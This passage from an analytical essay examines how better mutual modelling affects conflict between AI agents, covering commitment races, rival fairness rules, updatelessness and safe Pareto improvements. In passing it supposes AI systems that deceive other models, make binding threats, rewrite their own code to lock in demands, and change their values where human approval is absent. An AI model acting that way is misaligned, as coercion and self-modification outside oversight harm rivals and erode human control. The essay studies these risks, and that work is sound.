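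Unravelling can fail when the proof would help the other side win, as Japan's war plans would have in 1904. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how conditional disclosure could deal with such cases in theory. But rivals who distrust each other enough to fight may also distrust any procedure for sharing secrets. A side that asks for one also reveals that it has a secret advantage, which its rival can then look for.

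### Partial gains and uneven ones

Narrowing an honest disagreement never does harm when that disagreement is the only problem. But the third premise fails when one side uses what it learns to decide how much to demand. In the earlier bargaining example, a signal just accurate enough to act on raised the risk of war from zero to 24% because it led a cautious A to gamble. The same signal made war less likely when A was already gambling without it.

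The premise can still hold on average. Suppose half of all disputes are of the first kind and half of the second. The average risk of war is 20% without a signal. With a signal that is right with probability $a$, where $a$ is above 60%, it is

$$\frac{1-a}{2},$$

which is never more than 20% and falls to 5% at 90% accuracy. If more than half of the disputes start with a cautious A, however, a barely useful signal raises the average risk. So whether a partial gain helps depends on how carefully the parties were behaving before. Nuclear powers that avoid war because each is unsure what the other would tolerate are probably closer to the cautious case.

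The fourth premise matters because a shared mistake can prevent a fight. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 50%, both sides think it is 80%, and a fight would destroy 20% of the prize. A expects 64% of the prize from fighting and B expects 16%, so they can settle. Then B improves its model and learns the truth. B now expects 40% from fighting, while A still wants at least 64%, so no division gives them both enough. If A had learned the truth as well, they could have settled on any division that gave A between 40% and 60%.

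If A were careful, it would ask why B had suddenly become so confident. But B would gain by pretending to be confident, so A can learn little from B's refusal to settle. Roth and Murnighan's bargaining experiment points to the same difficulty, since bargainers disagreed more often when it wasn't common knowledge who knew what.

AI systems might not improve evenly at modelling each other. Hammond and colleagues warn that differences in size and training data may make it easier for some models to deceive others. The gap between AI systems and people could be wider. Goldstein cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, by now an old model, outperformed people on most tests of theory of mind. People, meanwhile, still can't read the plans of the AI systems they build.

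Developers could narrow such gaps by publishing tests of what their systems can predict, so that each side knows roughly how well others can model it. This would help most with the requirement that each side knows how far the other has improved. It would not make the two sides equal, and laboratory tests might miss what a system can do in a real dispute.

### What knowledge can undo

Some of the losses described earlier, such as the insurance lost to early news and the business deal lost because a simulation could reveal a password, did not lead to fights. These cases count against the claim that better modelling makes everyone better off, but not against the claim that it reduces fighting.

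Commitments are more worrying because transparency can support both peaceful and aggressive ones. The cooperative programs described earlier depend on reading each other's code. But a program that makes a threat or an extreme demand also benefits from having its code read, because its rival can see that it won't back down.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains how this could go wrong. He describes agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a strong enough reason to protect their reputation. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins if the other driver notices. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment may therefore have to yield, which gives it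 a reason to commit before checking what its rival has done.

Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it knew about its rival when it committed, not on clock time. An agent that commits a year after its rival, without learning what the rival did, is in the same position as one that committed at the same moment. If neither knows what the other has done when it commits, both may end up bound to fight.

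Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

These can clash. Suppose two systems have to divide 100 hours of computing time, and system B can use at most 50 of them.

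- The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, because no other division has a higher product than $50 \times 50$.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 hours and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could use.

If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand 117 hours in total, and each regards the other as a bully. Even if they know everything about each other by the time they meet, it won't help, because they are already bound by their commitments. If A had committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they would have demanded only 83 hours in total, and their demands would have been compatible.

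### How bad could the race be?

Deciding whether to look is itself a game of Chicken, in which committing without looking is like driving straight on. The drivers described earlier faced this game, and the arrival of drivers with foresight could raise the share of meetings that ended in a crash from 25% to 40%. This is a direct counterexample to the claim that better prediction means less fighting. Without foresight, a driver would have gained nothing by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, because no one would have seen it in time to swerve.

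The result is sensitive to what happens when both drivers look. Suppose that two drivers who look first can agree to swerve, so that each gets 3. Let $c$ be what each driver gets from a crash. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each commits without looking with probability

$$\frac{1}{3-c}.$$

With the original payoff of $c = 1$, each agent commits half the time and 25% of meetings end in a crash, the same as before anyone could look. If a crash is much worse, at $c = -7$, each agent commits a tenth of the time and 1% of meetings end in a crash. So agents that understand the stakes are less likely to race when a crash would be catastrophic.

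Kokotajlo worries that agents might commit before they understand the stakes. They would be better off as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. He also gives reasons why the problem could be worse among AI systems than among people. A system could bind itself permanently by changing its own code, whereas a person can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and they may not expect to meet enough powerful agents to need a reputation for standing firm. He doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he says he isn't certain that the problem is big.

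### Waiting, checking and hitting back

One reply is that capable agents don't have to hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligences that negotiate by simulating each other, argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it looks at its rival's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for others to simulate.

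The post also proposes a way to limit the damage when agents' demands are only slightly incompatible. Each agent commits to demanding a share of a pie and to a limited punishment for the other agent. An agent that demands 51% destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for each point its own share falls below 51%. Two such agents end up with 47% each. The same rule applies to larger demands.

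| Each agent demands | Each ends up with | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

The rule works well only if the two demands are nearly compatible. In the dispute over computing time, it would leave A with 33 hours and B with 17, and destroy the other 50. To avoid this loss, agents have to predict each other's idea of fairness before they commit, without examining each other too closely.

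The post's author soon came to doubt the solution. Thinking carefully about what to commit to may involve imagining the rival so accurately that it amounts to looking. An agent could also create a loophole by adding an exception to its policy, so that it yields to any rival that committed before realising the agent would make this exception. The exception seems harmless, because it can't encourage a rival that knows about it. But if many agents add it, those that commit rashly will win, and the race will begin again. The author now expects the rule only to keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

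Faster verification is another possible remedy. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before seeing the other's. A shorter delay makes this less likely, but it also makes an early commitment visible sooner, which increases the reward for committing first.

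An agent could also yield to a committed rival only some of the time. In Chicken with the original payoffs, two drivers who both swerve get 3 each, and one who commits to keep going gets 4 if the other swerves. Suppose the other driver keeps going anyway with probability $r$, and they crash. The committed driver then averages $4 - 3r$, so committing is worse for that driver than both swerving if $r$ is above 1/3.

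This works only if the rival knows about the policy before committing. If the rival commits anyway, perhaps because it doesn't look or has a different idea of what is fair, the policy causes crashes that yielding would have avoided.

### Deciding before learning

An agent could also try to make itself immune to harmful information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for \$100. If it lands tails, they pay you \$1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth \$450 on average.

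An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that looks best given what it believed before it learned anything, and then follows that policy whatever it learns. It would pay, and it would also do well in the entry game from the first section. An updateless player 1 could learn the state and still play safe. If player 2 knew that player 1 was updateless, player 2 would enter and both would get 2. Defenders of updatelessness therefore see no reason for such an agent to avoid information, because it responds to the news in the way its earlier self would have wanted.

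In a commitment race, though, the outcome depends on what that earlier self believed. With the original Chicken payoffs, a driver that must choose between always going straight and always swerving should go straight if it thinks the other is more likely than not to swerve. If both drivers start with that belief and fix their policies on it, they crash. Letting the policy depend on what the other driver does would avoid the crash, but it would also let the other driver win by committing. Two updateless agents can therefore end up competing to decide with the least information.

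An agent could instead act on what it works out by reasoning but not change its policy in response to new observations. It would then have no reason to avoid thinking. But reasoning about a rival can reveal what the rival will do, just as observing it can, so such an agent might still lose to one that committed without thinking.

Updatelessness therefore prevents information from doing harm in games where the best policy is clear in advance. It doesn't give agents with different starting beliefs a way to choose compatible policies. Superintelligent systems may find that most of what they could learn about each other is safe to act on, and coordinate easily, but no one has shown that they would.

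### Making failed bargaining cheaper

If some bargains are going to fail, agents could try to make failure less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea that the Center on Long-Term Risk credits to Oesterheld and Conitzer, is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, which is what defeated the two systems that divided computing time. The agenda describes two main forms:

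- In *simulated conflict*, agents bargain exactly as they would have done, but if talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.
- With a *surrogate goal*, an agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about some new goal than about the original one. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then target the new goal. The successor gives in as often as before, but if someone carries out a threat, the things the original agent cared about are unharmed.

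Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, a war would destroy 40 of that value, and each side has an even chance of winning. If talks fail, each side can expect 30 on average from a real war and 50 from a simulated one, which destroys nothing.

However, making a breakdown less harmful may encourage agents to demand more. Suppose an agent can have 50 for certain or demand 60 and risk a breakdown. If a breakdown is worth 30 to the agent, demanding 60 is better on average only if the other side accepts more than two thirds of the time. If a breakdown is worth 50, demanding 60 is better as long as the other side sometimes accepts. If the other side foresees this, it may refuse to take part in the simulated war.

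One condition that would reassure the counterpart is *participation independence*, meaning that the agent demands the same amount whether or not the counterpart takes part. Another is that the agent demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60 whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 with that foreknowledge, meets the first condition but not the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't yet know which condition counterparts would insist on.

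DiGiovanni and co-authors (2024) give conditions under which each agent prefers to take part in a safe Pareto improvement and ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely. The conditions include assumptions about what agents believe about those who refuse, and the ability to verify how another agent would have responded to different commitments. Safe Pareto improvements may therefore need very accurate modelling, which gives the original argument some support. But agents would be using that accuracy to check an agreement about what happens if bargaining fails, and they would have to make that agreement before committing to anything incompatible with it.

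The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because early systems or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then left no humans to ask, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.
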